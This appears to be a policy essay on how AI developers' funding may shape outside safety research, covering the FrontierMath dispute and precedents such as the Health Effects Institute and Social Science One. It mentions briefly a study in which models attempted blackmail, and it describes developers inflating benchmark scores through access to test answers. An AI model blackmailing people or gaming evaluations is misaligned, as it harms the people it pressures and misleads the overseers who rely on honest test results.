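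The evidence on agendas applies to AI more easily than the evidence on outcomes. In any field with more questions than money, a donor can steer researchers towards a topic without controlling their results. Donors' motives differ, however. A cigarette company knew its product killed people and wanted to hide this. An AI developer may sincerely want to know whether its models are safe but prefer not to pay for research on, say, its own legal liability.

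### The Grey Hoodie Project

Abdalla and Abdalla tried to find out how many academics had taken money from large technology companies. They named their paper after Project Whitecoat, a tobacco-industry scheme to recruit sympathetic scientists. They searched the public CVs and websites of 267 computer science research faculty at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto for grants or awards from any of 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

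Abdalla and Abdalla found such funding for 77 of the 149 professors whose funding they could determine, or 52%. Among those who had published at least one paper on AI ethics since 2015, the figure was 19 of 33, or 58%. When they also counted past jobs, internships and support during graduate study, the shares rose to 84% of all professors with known histories and 97% of the ethics group.

Of the professors who wrote about AI ethics, 58% had company funding, the same share as among all the professors who worked on AI (48 of 83). By this measure, the companies funded AI researchers in general, some of whom also wrote about ethics, and didn't single out ethicists. Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that the companies' interest in AI could be a confounding factor.

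The funding of 118 professors was unknown, so the true share with company grants could be anywhere from 29%, if none of them had any, to 73%, if all did. The estimate for known cases is probably somewhat high because one listed award was enough for a "yes", while a "no" required a reasonably complete CV. All four universities are elite and attract more company money than most. A single award at any point in a career also counted the same as continuous support.

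The project's most important limitation is that it measured who took money but didn't compare the questions or conclusions of funded and unfunded professors. Abdalla and Abdalla base their argument that funding influences research on the tobacco industry's history, studies from other fields, and individual cases. One case involves Eric Schmidt, whose money later went into several of the AI safety funds. He reportedly took advice on which AI ethicists his private foundation should support. Every foundation takes such advice, so it's hard to judge bias from this case without knowing who was turned down and why.

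Early readers of the paper objected that peer review would catch biased work. Abdalla and Abdalla gave a good answer, that medicine has peer review too and the funding effect still exists there. Reviewers judge each paper individually and can't reject one because only work of its kind found a sponsor. Abdalla and Abdalla are careful not to accuse anyone of intending to corrupt research, and they disclose their own ties to industry. Mohamed Abdalla had been an intern at Google, and one of his funders got about a third of its money from industry.

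### Newer studies

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) tracks industry funding over a longer period. Industry funded 0.6% of papers at top AI conferences in 1998 and 9% in 2022, although its funding declined somewhat after 2020. Public bodies and nonprofits still support most AI research. Papers with Big Tech money get more citations, so their influence is greater than their share of papers. The estimate relies on funding information in Scopus, a database of publications. Companies also provide support other than grants, and the estimate could easily miss a study that used donated credits.

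The closest measurement of an agenda effect in technology research comes from work on social media. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found industry ties in 49% of the research it examined. These ties were unusually common in research on how users share misinformation and sparse in research on how platforms work. There were also nearly twice as many papers on sharing misinformation as on how platforms work. Platform companies presumably prefer research that attributes the spread of falsehoods to users rather than to ranking algorithms.

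The study doesn't claim to prove that company money redirected anyone. A scholar who distrusts the platforms may study their algorithms and also refuse their money, which would produce the same pattern without any influence from the donor. But the method could work for AI safety. Researchers could classify several hundred papers as dealing with criminals' misuse of models, the models' own behaviour, or the developers' decisions, and check whether company ties are equally common in each group. The papers on developers' decisions would deserve the most attention, because developers' calls for research have so far included little on that subject.

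*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) argues that funding calls written in technical language discourage research with human participants before anyone has drafted a proposal, and gives OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the UK-led Alignment Project as examples. This is plausible, but both programmes were openly about alignment, and the Alignment Project did pay for economists and invite cognitive scientists. Cost may be a large part of the explanation, since studies with people are expensive and the paper itself asks funders to allow for this.

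### The FrontierMath dispute

The best-documented dispute over a developer's influence on outside AI research concerns FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. In 2024 OpenAI paid Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, to produce 300 problems for it. This was commissioned work, not a safety grant, but it raised many of the same questions. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms. OpenAI owned the problems and had access to them and their solutions, apart from a set that Epoch planned to hold back. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with others and its permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly.

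Before announcing the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024, Epoch asked for permission to name OpenAI, but it received permission only around the launch of OpenAI's o3 model on 20 December. OpenAI said that o3 had solved over 25% of the problems, when the previous best was 2%. On the same day, Epoch published a new version of its paper with an acknowledgment of OpenAI's support. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the four earlier versions had not mentioned the company.

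More than 60 mathematicians had contributed problems to the benchmark, and many didn't know who was paying for it. To keep the answers from AI companies, they had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch had told them not to email each other about the problems. Most believed that only Epoch would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. OpenAI already had most of the answers while they were taking these precautions.

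Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, apologised in a reply to the post and wrote that the contract "specifically prevented us from disclosing information about the funding source". Epoch's official statement, however, says that the contract allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Both can be true if only the company's name was secret. Besiroglu wrote that Epoch had told some mathematicians about the funding without naming the company, whereas in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) the director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote that it had told those who explicitly asked about OpenAI. The accounts are not entirely consistent, but in all of them Epoch could have told its contributors more than it did.

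#### Why access to the answers was a problem

A company that has the answers to a test can train its model on them. Besiroglu wrote that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to do this. One contributor replied that even a written promise wouldn't be very reassuring, because outsiders can't easily check it and developers often train on test data without noticing.

Other readers worried that a developer could use the problems more subtly, by picking the version of a model that scores best on them. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions, all of which would solve 10% of such problems in the long run, and tests each on the same 250 problems. Chance alone would make the scores vary by about two percentage points, and the best of the 20 would typically score 13% or 14%. The developer could publish that score without having trained on any of the problems. Access to the problems also lets the developer see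 quickly which changes help, an advantage its competitors don't have. OpenAI denied having used the problems to guide o3's development.

As a safeguard, Epoch planned to give OpenAI the questions but not the solutions for a set of 50 problems. Besiroglu's reply read as though this set already existed, but Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote at about the same time that Epoch was still developing it. He believed OpenAI's score was genuine but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had done its own test.

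#### A result the funder didn't want

*OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch published that test in April 2025. The publicly released o3 scored about 10%, far below the figure OpenAI had announced. *Nobody's perfect OpenAI o3 o4 reasoning models have some kinks* quotes Epoch as saying that OpenAI may have used more computing power, better supporting software, or a different selection of problems. OpenAI's version had 180 problems and Epoch's had 290. The gap therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI cheated. The result was still embarrassing, and Epoch could publish it because the contract left it free to evaluate models.

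Epoch then changed its practices. In June 2025 it conceded that OpenAI's exclusive access had "diminished confidence" in the scores of OpenAI's models. It promised to own its future benchmarks, offer all companies access on equal terms, and tell every contributor who was paying. In 2026 it tested a Google system for mathematicians without letting the developers see the problems. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that Epoch's staff typed in the problems and collected the answers themselves. The system solved 23 of 48. Google DeepMind paid for that evaluation, so a company can evidently pay for a test without seeing the problems.

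Epoch is the sole owner of its newest benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, which launched in July 2026. The problems are unsolved, but Epoch sells the programs that check proposed solutions. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says that anyone can buy them and that OpenAI was the only customer at launch. Selling to anyone is fairer than granting exclusive access by contract, but a nonprofit with one customer for a product still has a reason to keep that customer satisfied.

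In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer takes a harsher view, describing the arrangement as a secret payment in return for privileged access. The facts largely support that description. They don't show that OpenAI influenced any score Epoch published, and the April test is evidence that it didn't. But OpenAI did control when the public learned of its role and who else could see the problems. Both affected how much anyone could trust the benchmark during the two months in which it became famous.

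### Unwelcome results and other funders' agendas

Epoch's 10% score and the Anthropic fellows' demonstration of models attempting blackmail, apparently including Claude, show that some people with a developer's money will publish bad news about it, but they don't rule out that the funding makes such news rarer. Among the most cited clinical trials, 24 of the 303 funded by industry alone failed to favour the sponsor's product. Listing those 24 trials would not remove the funding effect in the other 279.

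Another defence is that every funder has an agenda. This is true, and in AI safety the philanthropists' agenda may well matter more than the companies', because philanthropists give much more. Epoch AI's *Funders*, for example, lists about $48 million from Coefficient Giving since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. A researcher at Epoch who wanted to protect the organisation's income would worry more about displeasing Coefficient than OpenAI. Governments also have aims. Britain's, for example, wants its citizens to trust and use AI.

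Financial and nonfinancial interests differ in kind. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* argues that the evidence of a biasing effect is strongest for commercial sponsorship and researchers' financial ties, and that everyone has opinions but a sponsor's money amplifies one set of them. A foundation that believes AI is dangerous may neglect research suggesting that it isn't, which affects what is studied. But the foundation doesn't lose sales if a model fails a test, so it has less reason to mind the result of any particular study. Charitable money can also come with a financial interest, though. Epoch, for instance, invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares as part of a diversified portfolio.

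### Proposals that nobody writes

Published criticism is a poor measure of self-censorship because it comes from the people who weren't deterred. Suppose 40 researchers want to study whether a developer breaks its own safety rules. Thirty-six assume that a fund with that developer's money would never pay for this, so they propose a topic they think is more likely to be funded. The other four apply to do the study. The fund is fair and accepts a quarter of proposals on every subject, so one of the four gets a grant and publishes a damning report.

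If all 40 had applied, this fund would have supported ten critical studies instead of one. The other nine were never proposed, so they would not appear among the rejected proposals or the blocked papers even if the fund disclosed every application. An auditor would find no bias, because the critics who applied succeeded as often as everyone else, and the fund can show the damning report to anyone who doubts its independence.

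Asking researchers whether they have avoided a subject helps only a little, because some won't admit it and others never noticed doing it. *The 'snowball effect'* notes that there is little research on how scientists decide whether to seek industry money, even from tobacco companies, though academics have otherwise studied that industry closely. In AI, the closest evidence is what Longpre and colleagues heard informally about researchers choosing milder attacks, but those accounts concern access to models, not the renewal of grants.

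A better test would be an experiment in which a funder sends the same call for proposals to two randomly chosen groups of researchers, naming a developer as the donor in one version and a foundation in the other. If 15% of the proposals to the foundation examined developers' conduct and only 5% of those to the developer did, the donor's name would be the likely reason. The AI Safety Fund could provide a rougher test if it held another open call. An independent administrator issued its first three calls, and the donors' own association would issue the next. A drop in proposals to examine developers' conduct would suggest that the donors' closer involvement had discouraged them, though other changes since 2024 could also explain it.

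### Which routes the evidence supports

Of the four, topic-setting has the strongest evidence for AI safety grants. Developers' calls for proposals list the subjects they will fund, OpenAI put its own line of research at the top of its list in 2023, and the AI Safety Fund restricted its calls on cybersecurity and agents to deployed models. These choices very likely had some effect on what researchers proposed. How much they changed the field as a whole is unknown, since nobody seems to have done a study of AI safety comparable to the 2026 study of social media.

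Developers choose many of the recipients, but no one has tested whether they discriminate against critics. The rejected proposals would settle the question, but the developers have not published them. The AI Safety Fund's assurance that critics could apply is welcome, but it can't substitute for that evidence.

Control over publication is documented in the FrontierMath case, where the contract restricted disclosure of the sponsor and sharing of the data. Safety grants could allow similar control, though the terms OpenAI has published are mostly light. No developer is known to have blocked a grantee's paper, but a researcher bound by a confidentiality clause might not be free to report it.

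It is plausible that researchers funded by AI developers censor themselves, but almost no one has tested this. The risk is probably highest for people who depend on one company for their next few months of income, such as a fellow hoping for an extension or a job, and lowest for a professor with several funders. There are also too few comparable studies of AI safety to detect an effect of funding on results, even one as large as the gap among the clinical trials.

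## Ways to separate donors from the research they fund

A developer that pays for outside research can influence it through six decisions: how much money to give, what to study, who gets the grants, what grantees may publish, whether the money continues, and who can use the company's models or data. A donor that leaves the choice of projects and grantees to others can still stop paying or close a researcher's account. Fields with a longer history of industry funding than AI safety have tried to take these decisions away from donors, with mixed results.

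### Six controls and how to remove them

Voluntary donors decide how much to give, and too small a grant can prevent researchers from studying a question even if no one forbids it. OpenAI's mental health grants, for example, were too small for most long-term studies of patients. A government can set the amount instead by imposing a levy. Without a levy, a company can bind itself to a formula, such as a percentage of its revenue or, as some people have called for, of its research budget.

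A donor will always have some influence on the agenda, since it won't give money for a subject it doesn't care about. But it can name the broad field and let a committee of researchers choose the individual questions. The committee should also set aside some money for proposals that fit none of its questions, because its members have blind spots too.

Letting outside reviewers choose which projects to fund helps only if someone other than the donor appoints them, because a company that picks the reviewers can pick people who think as it does. It is also safer if the donor never sees the proposals, especially the rejected ones, from which a company could learn who wanted to investigate it.

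A single clause in the grant agreement can bar donors from approving, delaying or blocking papers. Research on dangerous capabilities may need an exception that gives an independent reviewer a fixed number of days to remove hazardous details. The fund should also publicly list each project when it starts, so that readers notice if its results are never published.

A donor that can decline to renew its funding has power over results it has already paid for. Suppose a fund's researchers publish a damaging paper at a random point in a donor's commitment. If the donor commits one year at a time, the fund has an average of six months of guaranteed money left. With five-year commitments, it has an average of two and a half years, enough to finish most projects and look for another donor. A paper published in the last months of a five-year commitment is as risky as one published late in a one-year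 commitment, so it helps to stagger the commitments. If five donors give equal amounts and one commitment ends each year, only a fifth of the fund's income is up for renewal at a time.

A developer's control over access to its models is the hardest kind of control to remove. Researchers can replace one donor's money with another's, but only Anthropic can provide an unreleased version of Claude. A fund can avoid this problem by supporting only work on open-weight models, but this leaves out much of what outsiders most need to examine. Otherwise, the company has to promise access by contract, ideally to an independent body that decides which researchers may use it.

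### The Health Effects Institute

In 1977 the US Clean Air Act required vehicle companies to test the health effects of their emissions. In *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, Greenbaum (2022) describes the result as "dueling, defensive science" from an industry and a regulator that got on badly. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the companies' chief executives decided they needed research both sides could trust, so in 1980 they launched the Health Effects Institute (HEI), a nonprofit that both would pay for. Greenbaum was HEI's president when he gave this account.

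EPA's *Health Effects Institute (2020-2025)* records a five-year, $25 million grant to the Health Effects Institute (HEI), about twice the size of the whole AI Safety Fund. The EPA had also awarded HEI $25 million over five years in 2011, according to Environmental Protection's *EPA Awards $25M to Support HEI Research on Air Quality* (2011), so the later grant was worth less after inflation. HEI describes its funding as balanced between government and industry, but the EPA's grant record doesn't show how much industry contributed.

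The sponsors have an important power over HEI's governance because the head of the EPA and the core industry sponsors must agree to the members of its board, none of whom can be affiliated with a sponsor. The board appoints two scientific committees without asking the sponsors. The research committee runs competitions and recommends studies, and the separate review committee examines the results. HEI's *Strategic Research Plan 2025–2030* (2025) explains that sponsors and others can suggest priorities, but the committees make the final choice. Sponsors renew their support every five years, based on a new research plan.

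HEI's rules on publication are stricter than those of any AI programme described so far. Researchers may publish in journals, but they must also write a comprehensive report of every analysis they performed. HEI publishes the report whether the findings are positive or negative, with a critique by the review committee. A researcher therefore can't leave out failed experiments, as a recipient of OpenAI's Fast Grants could. HEI also refuses to take policy positions, because its board worried that people would read later findings as a defence of its earlier statements.

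The best test of the arrangement came after the US set new air pollution standards in 1997. Industry groups and lawmakers questioned two studies behind the standards that had linked fine particles to higher death rates. HEI organised an independent reanalysis with access to all the data. According to the Health Effects Institute's *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025), the reanalysis confirmed the original findings in 2000. HEI thus strengthened the case for regulating pollution even though carmakers helped to fund it. That is impressive, although the result suited its other main sponsor, the EPA.

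Most accounts of HEI's independence come from HEI itself. *Air Quality Standards* (1986), an outside assessment by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, found that EPA and industry officials both considered the research credible and objective. But HEI had finished only four of its 49 projects by then, and the officials worked for its sponsors. GAO also reported that the EPA rated at least 44% of the research as highly relevant to current policy. Up to 56% may therefore have been less useful to the agency, which is one drawback of letting independent scientists choose the research.

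HEI probably worked because its two main sponsors wanted different things and each could object if the other gained an advantage. The law also required the companies to test their emissions, so they needed results that the regulator would believe. Having many corporate sponsors helps too. HEI listed 19 vehicle and engine makers as sponsors in 2025. If they gave equal amounts and together supplied half the money, the budget would shrink by less than 3% if one withdrew in protest. The AI Safety Fund had four corporate donors and no regulator among its funders, and no law required the donors to produce such research.

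### Social Science One and Facebook's data

Two American professors created Social Science One in 2018 to try to solve the problem of researchers' access to company information. King and Persily (2019) write in *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships* that companies won't give any one researcher both complete access to sensitive information and the freedom to publish without approval. Companies give that access to employees and consultants, but not to outside academics, who can publish freely.

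Their solution was to give inside access and the freedom to publish to different people. A small group of senior academics would sign confidentiality agreements, see whatever they needed inside Facebook, and give up the right to publish freely from it. They would decide which data could answer useful questions and run an open competition for researchers to use them. The winners could publish without Facebook's approval. If Facebook broke its side of the agreement, the senior academics would have to tell the public, and they wouldn't need the company's permission.

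The funding was also well protected from donor influence. Eight foundations, chosen partly for their ideological variety, paid into a common pool, and none of them could fund a study alone. Hewlett Foundation's *Social Science Research Council* (2018) records its own contribution of $950,000 for 12 months. Facebook and the foundations appointed the first co-chairs but had no role in choosing reviewers or making awards. The Social Science Research Council, an American nonprofit, handled the money and convened the peer reviewers.

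The project failed because scholars could not get all the data they needed. In August 2019 the foundations wrote that 83 scholars had won support but had received only part of the data they expected, making some of the studies impossible. They gave Facebook until 30 September to deliver the rest. Nelson (2019), in *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson*, promised to pay the current researchers in full whatever happened, so they kept their grants despite the delay. The Hewlett Foundation and its partners then ended their support, and the original project wound down at the end of the year.

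The people involved describe this differently. The foundations blamed technical and legal difficulties that no party had fully understood. In a joint statement with Facebook, Social Science One thanked the foundations for support over a "planned one year term", which makes their departure sound routine. That December, the academics used their right to complain. Social Science One's *Public statement from the Co-Chairs and European Advisory Committee* (2019) calls the data released so far "extremely limited in scientific value" and says Facebook had provided nothing close to adequate access. Facebook may have had good privacy reasons for the delay, but a company that wanted to avoid scrutiny could have given the same reasons.

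The full dataset arrived in February 2020, after the foundations had left. King and Persily described it as more than 10 trillion numbers about 38 million web links shared on Facebook. In September 2021, after researchers had been using the data for a year and a half, Facebook admitted that it had accidentally left out US users with no detectable political leaning, about half of its users in the country. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) repeated their study with the corrected numbers in an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*. They had originally found that the dataset overstated the share of clicks that went to fake news by up to four times, because it covered only widely shared links. The corrected figure was three times, so the error had made Facebook look slightly worse than it was, which makes a deliberate omission unlikely.

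Facebook's owner, Meta, later worked with academics on a study of the 2020 US election, without the intermediary. Meta wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the outside researchers had full independence and took no pay from it. In an interview with Tech Policy Press, *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, Michael Wagner, a professor who observed the project throughout, stands by his judgement that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy, but that the researchers had "independence by permission" and that others should not copy the arrangement.

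In both projects the company could withhold what the researchers needed. Social Science One's right to complain in public was useful, but complaining couldn't make Facebook release the data. It would have been better to invite proposals only after Facebook had delivered the dataset. A fund for AI evaluations could likewise wait to open its call for proposals until the developer has given an independent body working access to the model.

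### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World had far more money than HEI. When the foundation started in 2017, Philip Morris International, which makes Marlboro cigarettes outside the US, pledged about $80 million a year for 12 years. The foundation promised in its founding documents to be independent of the company, and a former World Health Organization (WHO) official ran it.

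The WHO refused to work with the foundation and urged governments to do the same. A group of North American public health schools pledged not to take its money. They objected partly to any cigarette company paying for research on smoking, but the foundation's purpose was also a problem. It wanted to help smokers switch to less harmful products, which Philip Morris was selling. Even an independent board that followed this mission could fund research that helped the donor.

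Supporters and critics still disagree about the foundation's work. Supporters argued that it paid for neglected research that could save smokers' lives, while critics saw a campaign to repair the company's reputation. Philip Morris had made a long commitment but reduced its payments, and in 2023 the two sides ended the agreement with a final grant of $122.5 million. The foundation has since changed its name and stopped taking tobacco money.

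A generous pledge from a single AI developer does very little to separate the developer from the research it funds. A developer that provides all the money and writes the mission sets the research agenda, even if others make every later decision. A long-term pledge also needs terms that the donor can't renegotiate.

### Britain's gambling levy

Until 2025, Britain relied on donations from gambling companies to pay for research, prevention and treatment of gambling harm. The companies had to give something to an approved organisation but could decide how much. Most of the money went to GambleAware, a charity that said the industry had no influence over its work. Some academics disputed this and refused such funding.

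A 2005 law allowed the government to impose a levy on gambling operators, but no government used the power for almost twenty years. The levy took effect in April 2025. Operators now pay between 0.1% and 1.1% of their revenue after winnings, depending on the type of gambling, and the government expected this to raise about £100 million a year. A fifth of the money is for research, mostly through UK Research and Innovation, the public funder that also backs the Alignment Project. That would be about £20 million a year, compared with £27 million for the Alignment Project's only round so far.

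The levy removes more of the donors' control than the other precedents do. A gambling company can't pay less because it dislikes a study, and it doesn't help choose the next one. It is too early to judge the research the levy funds. The transition also had a drawback, because GambleAware decided to close once the levy replaced its income.

The levy gives control to the government, which has its own interests because it collects tax from gambling companies. The government can change the levy's rates or how the money is divided. The research budget also grows when people gamble more. The levy funds researchers without giving them the operators' records of who bets and loses, so they may face the same problem as the scholars who waited for Facebook's data.

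### How the AI programmes compare

The table shows who holds each control in five AI programmes. It covers the AI Safety Fund both before and after its administrator closed. Anthropic's programme is the example of a fellowship, and OpenAI's is the example of free credits. An empty cell means the published terms don't make clear who holds that control.

| Programme | Amount | Agenda | Selection | Publication | Renewal | Access |
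|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund, before June 2025 | Donors | The fund's calls | Evaluators for a fund "independent of its funders" | Open release preferred, with justified exceptions | | Mostly models already on the market |
| AI Safety Fund, since June 2025 | Donors | The Forum, for "urgent bottlenecks" | The Forum makes the awards | | | |
| Alignment Project | Each donor | UK institute's list, with room for other topics | Expert panels, but each funder may score by its own criteria | Depends on the funder | | |
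| Superalignment Fast Grants | OpenAI and Eric Schmidt | OpenAI's list | OpenAI | Recipients expected to publish | One year at first for student fellows | |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | Anthropic | Mentors propose, fellows choose | | | Anthropic could extend the October 2025 cohort | Mainly open models and public interfaces |
| OpenAI's Researcher Access Program | OpenAI, usually up to $1,000 | Researchers, within OpenAI's priorities | OpenAI | No approval needed | New application to OpenAI | OpenAI, which can suspend accounts |

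Donors choose the amount in every row of the table. No programme guarantees researchers money beyond the first award, although the Canadian grants in the Alignment Project may run for a second year.

The two rows for the AI Safety Fund differ mostly because the fund published detailed criteria for its 2024 competitions, while the Frontier Model Forum has so far given only one sentence about how it will use the fund's remaining money.

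Programmes with more company control don't always place more restrictions on publishing. OpenAI has most of the control over its credit programme but doesn't ask to approve papers. The Alignment Project has a much more independent agenda, but one of its funders might give a researcher a contract that limits publication.

### Designs for AI money

In a pooled blind fund, several donors pay into one account, and the administrator doesn't tell donors who applied or researchers whose money they received. The foundations that funded Social Science One accepted much of this arrangement. It would protect researchers less in AI because there are so few large developers. If Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were the only donors and gave equal amounts, someone who studied Claude would know that Anthropic had paid for about a quarter of the work. But Anthropic couldn't withdraw its money from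 that study alone, and if it left the fund, the fund would lose a quarter of its income, not all of it as it would with a single donor.

Developers have started to use independent regranters, organisations that take a donor's money and choose the recipients themselves. In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let the Simons Foundation make the awards in their programme for mathematicians. Safety research could use the same arrangement with little change. However, a regranter that hopes for another gift has a reason to please the donor, and Meridian's closure showed how vulnerable a fund is when its administrator runs short of work. A donor could reduce both risks by paying several years of grants and running costs into a trust at the start. King and Persily suggested a similar arrangement in 2019, in which companies would pay into an independent trust that would pass the money on to researchers.

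A levy would raise much more. At 0.1%, the lowest rate in the gambling levy, OpenAI would owe about $20 million a year based on its revenue run rate at the end of 2025, and Anthropic about $65 million based on its run rate in July 2026. Together they would owe about $85 million a year. The programmes for outside safety research have announced about $89 million in total since 2023, including some public and philanthropic money. But a legislature would have to pass the levy, and a country acting alone would have to decide which part of a global company's revenue to charge and separate Google's and Microsoft's AI business from the rest.

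Until a government does this, a trust funded by several developers and at least one public body looks like the best option. Ideally, the public body would be a regulator with a reason to want results unwelcome to the developers, as the EPA had. The AI Safety Fund has less than $2.8 million left, which is hardly enough to justify a new institution, so the better time to insist on these terms is when the companies next announce a joint fund.

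### What independence would cost

Companies can share their expertise with a fund they don't control, though they may put less effort into it. Developers would object that an independent fund loses this expertise, and the Forum defends its closeness to them on the same grounds. To keep its sponsors' expertise, HEI lets them advise on priorities without a vote. Social Science One's senior academics worked with Facebook's data scientists for the same reason.

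Independent review also takes time. At HEI, outside experts score the applications, the research committee ranks the best, and the board approves them. Reviewers then examine each final report, and some studies are audited. That pace suits emission standards that last for years, but an AI model may be obsolete within months. But the delays in AI funding have had other causes. The AI Safety Fund had much simpler safeguards but still took more than a year over its second round, while the Alignment Project scheduled one week for its experts to judge the first applications. An independent fund could keep a standing panel for small, urgent grants and let researchers publish early results before the full review.

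Companies might also give less if they got less in return. Suppose a developer would put $10 million into a programme it runs but only $6 million into an independent one. If it spends a third of the $10 million on projects that an independent panel would have rejected, about $6.7 million still goes to work the panel would have wanted, so the field is slightly better off with the company's programme. The independent programme does better on this measure only if the company spends more than 40% of its money on projects the panel would have rejected. For mathematical research on alignment, the larger programme may well be better. For tests of the donor's own models, the independent programme is probably worth more despite its smaller budget, because people are more likely to believe the results.

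Companies sometimes give money without choosing the recipients. OpenAI says its $7.5 million for the Alignment Project gave it no influence over who was selected. Publicity and goodwill were apparently enough reason to give, at least for a gift of that size.

The security of unreleased models is the most serious objection. A leak could give criminals a dangerous capability or competitors a trade secret, so a developer can't give every grant winner access. Social Science One's division of roles might help. A small vetted group would work inside the company, and other researchers would study what that group could safely release. *Alternatives to Social Science One* (Levi and Rajala, 2020) considers such an intermediary reasonable for highly sensitive data about individuals but doubts that it suits every kind of data. Similarly, tests of whether an AI model helps with biological weapons may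 need that much protection, but a safe harbour would be enough for studies of its political bias.

The vetted group would also have to check what the company gives it. Facebook gave its academic partners a dataset that left out half of its American users. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by providing a model with different safeguards from the version it later sells. The group could repeat some of its tests on the public version after release and ask the company to explain any large difference.
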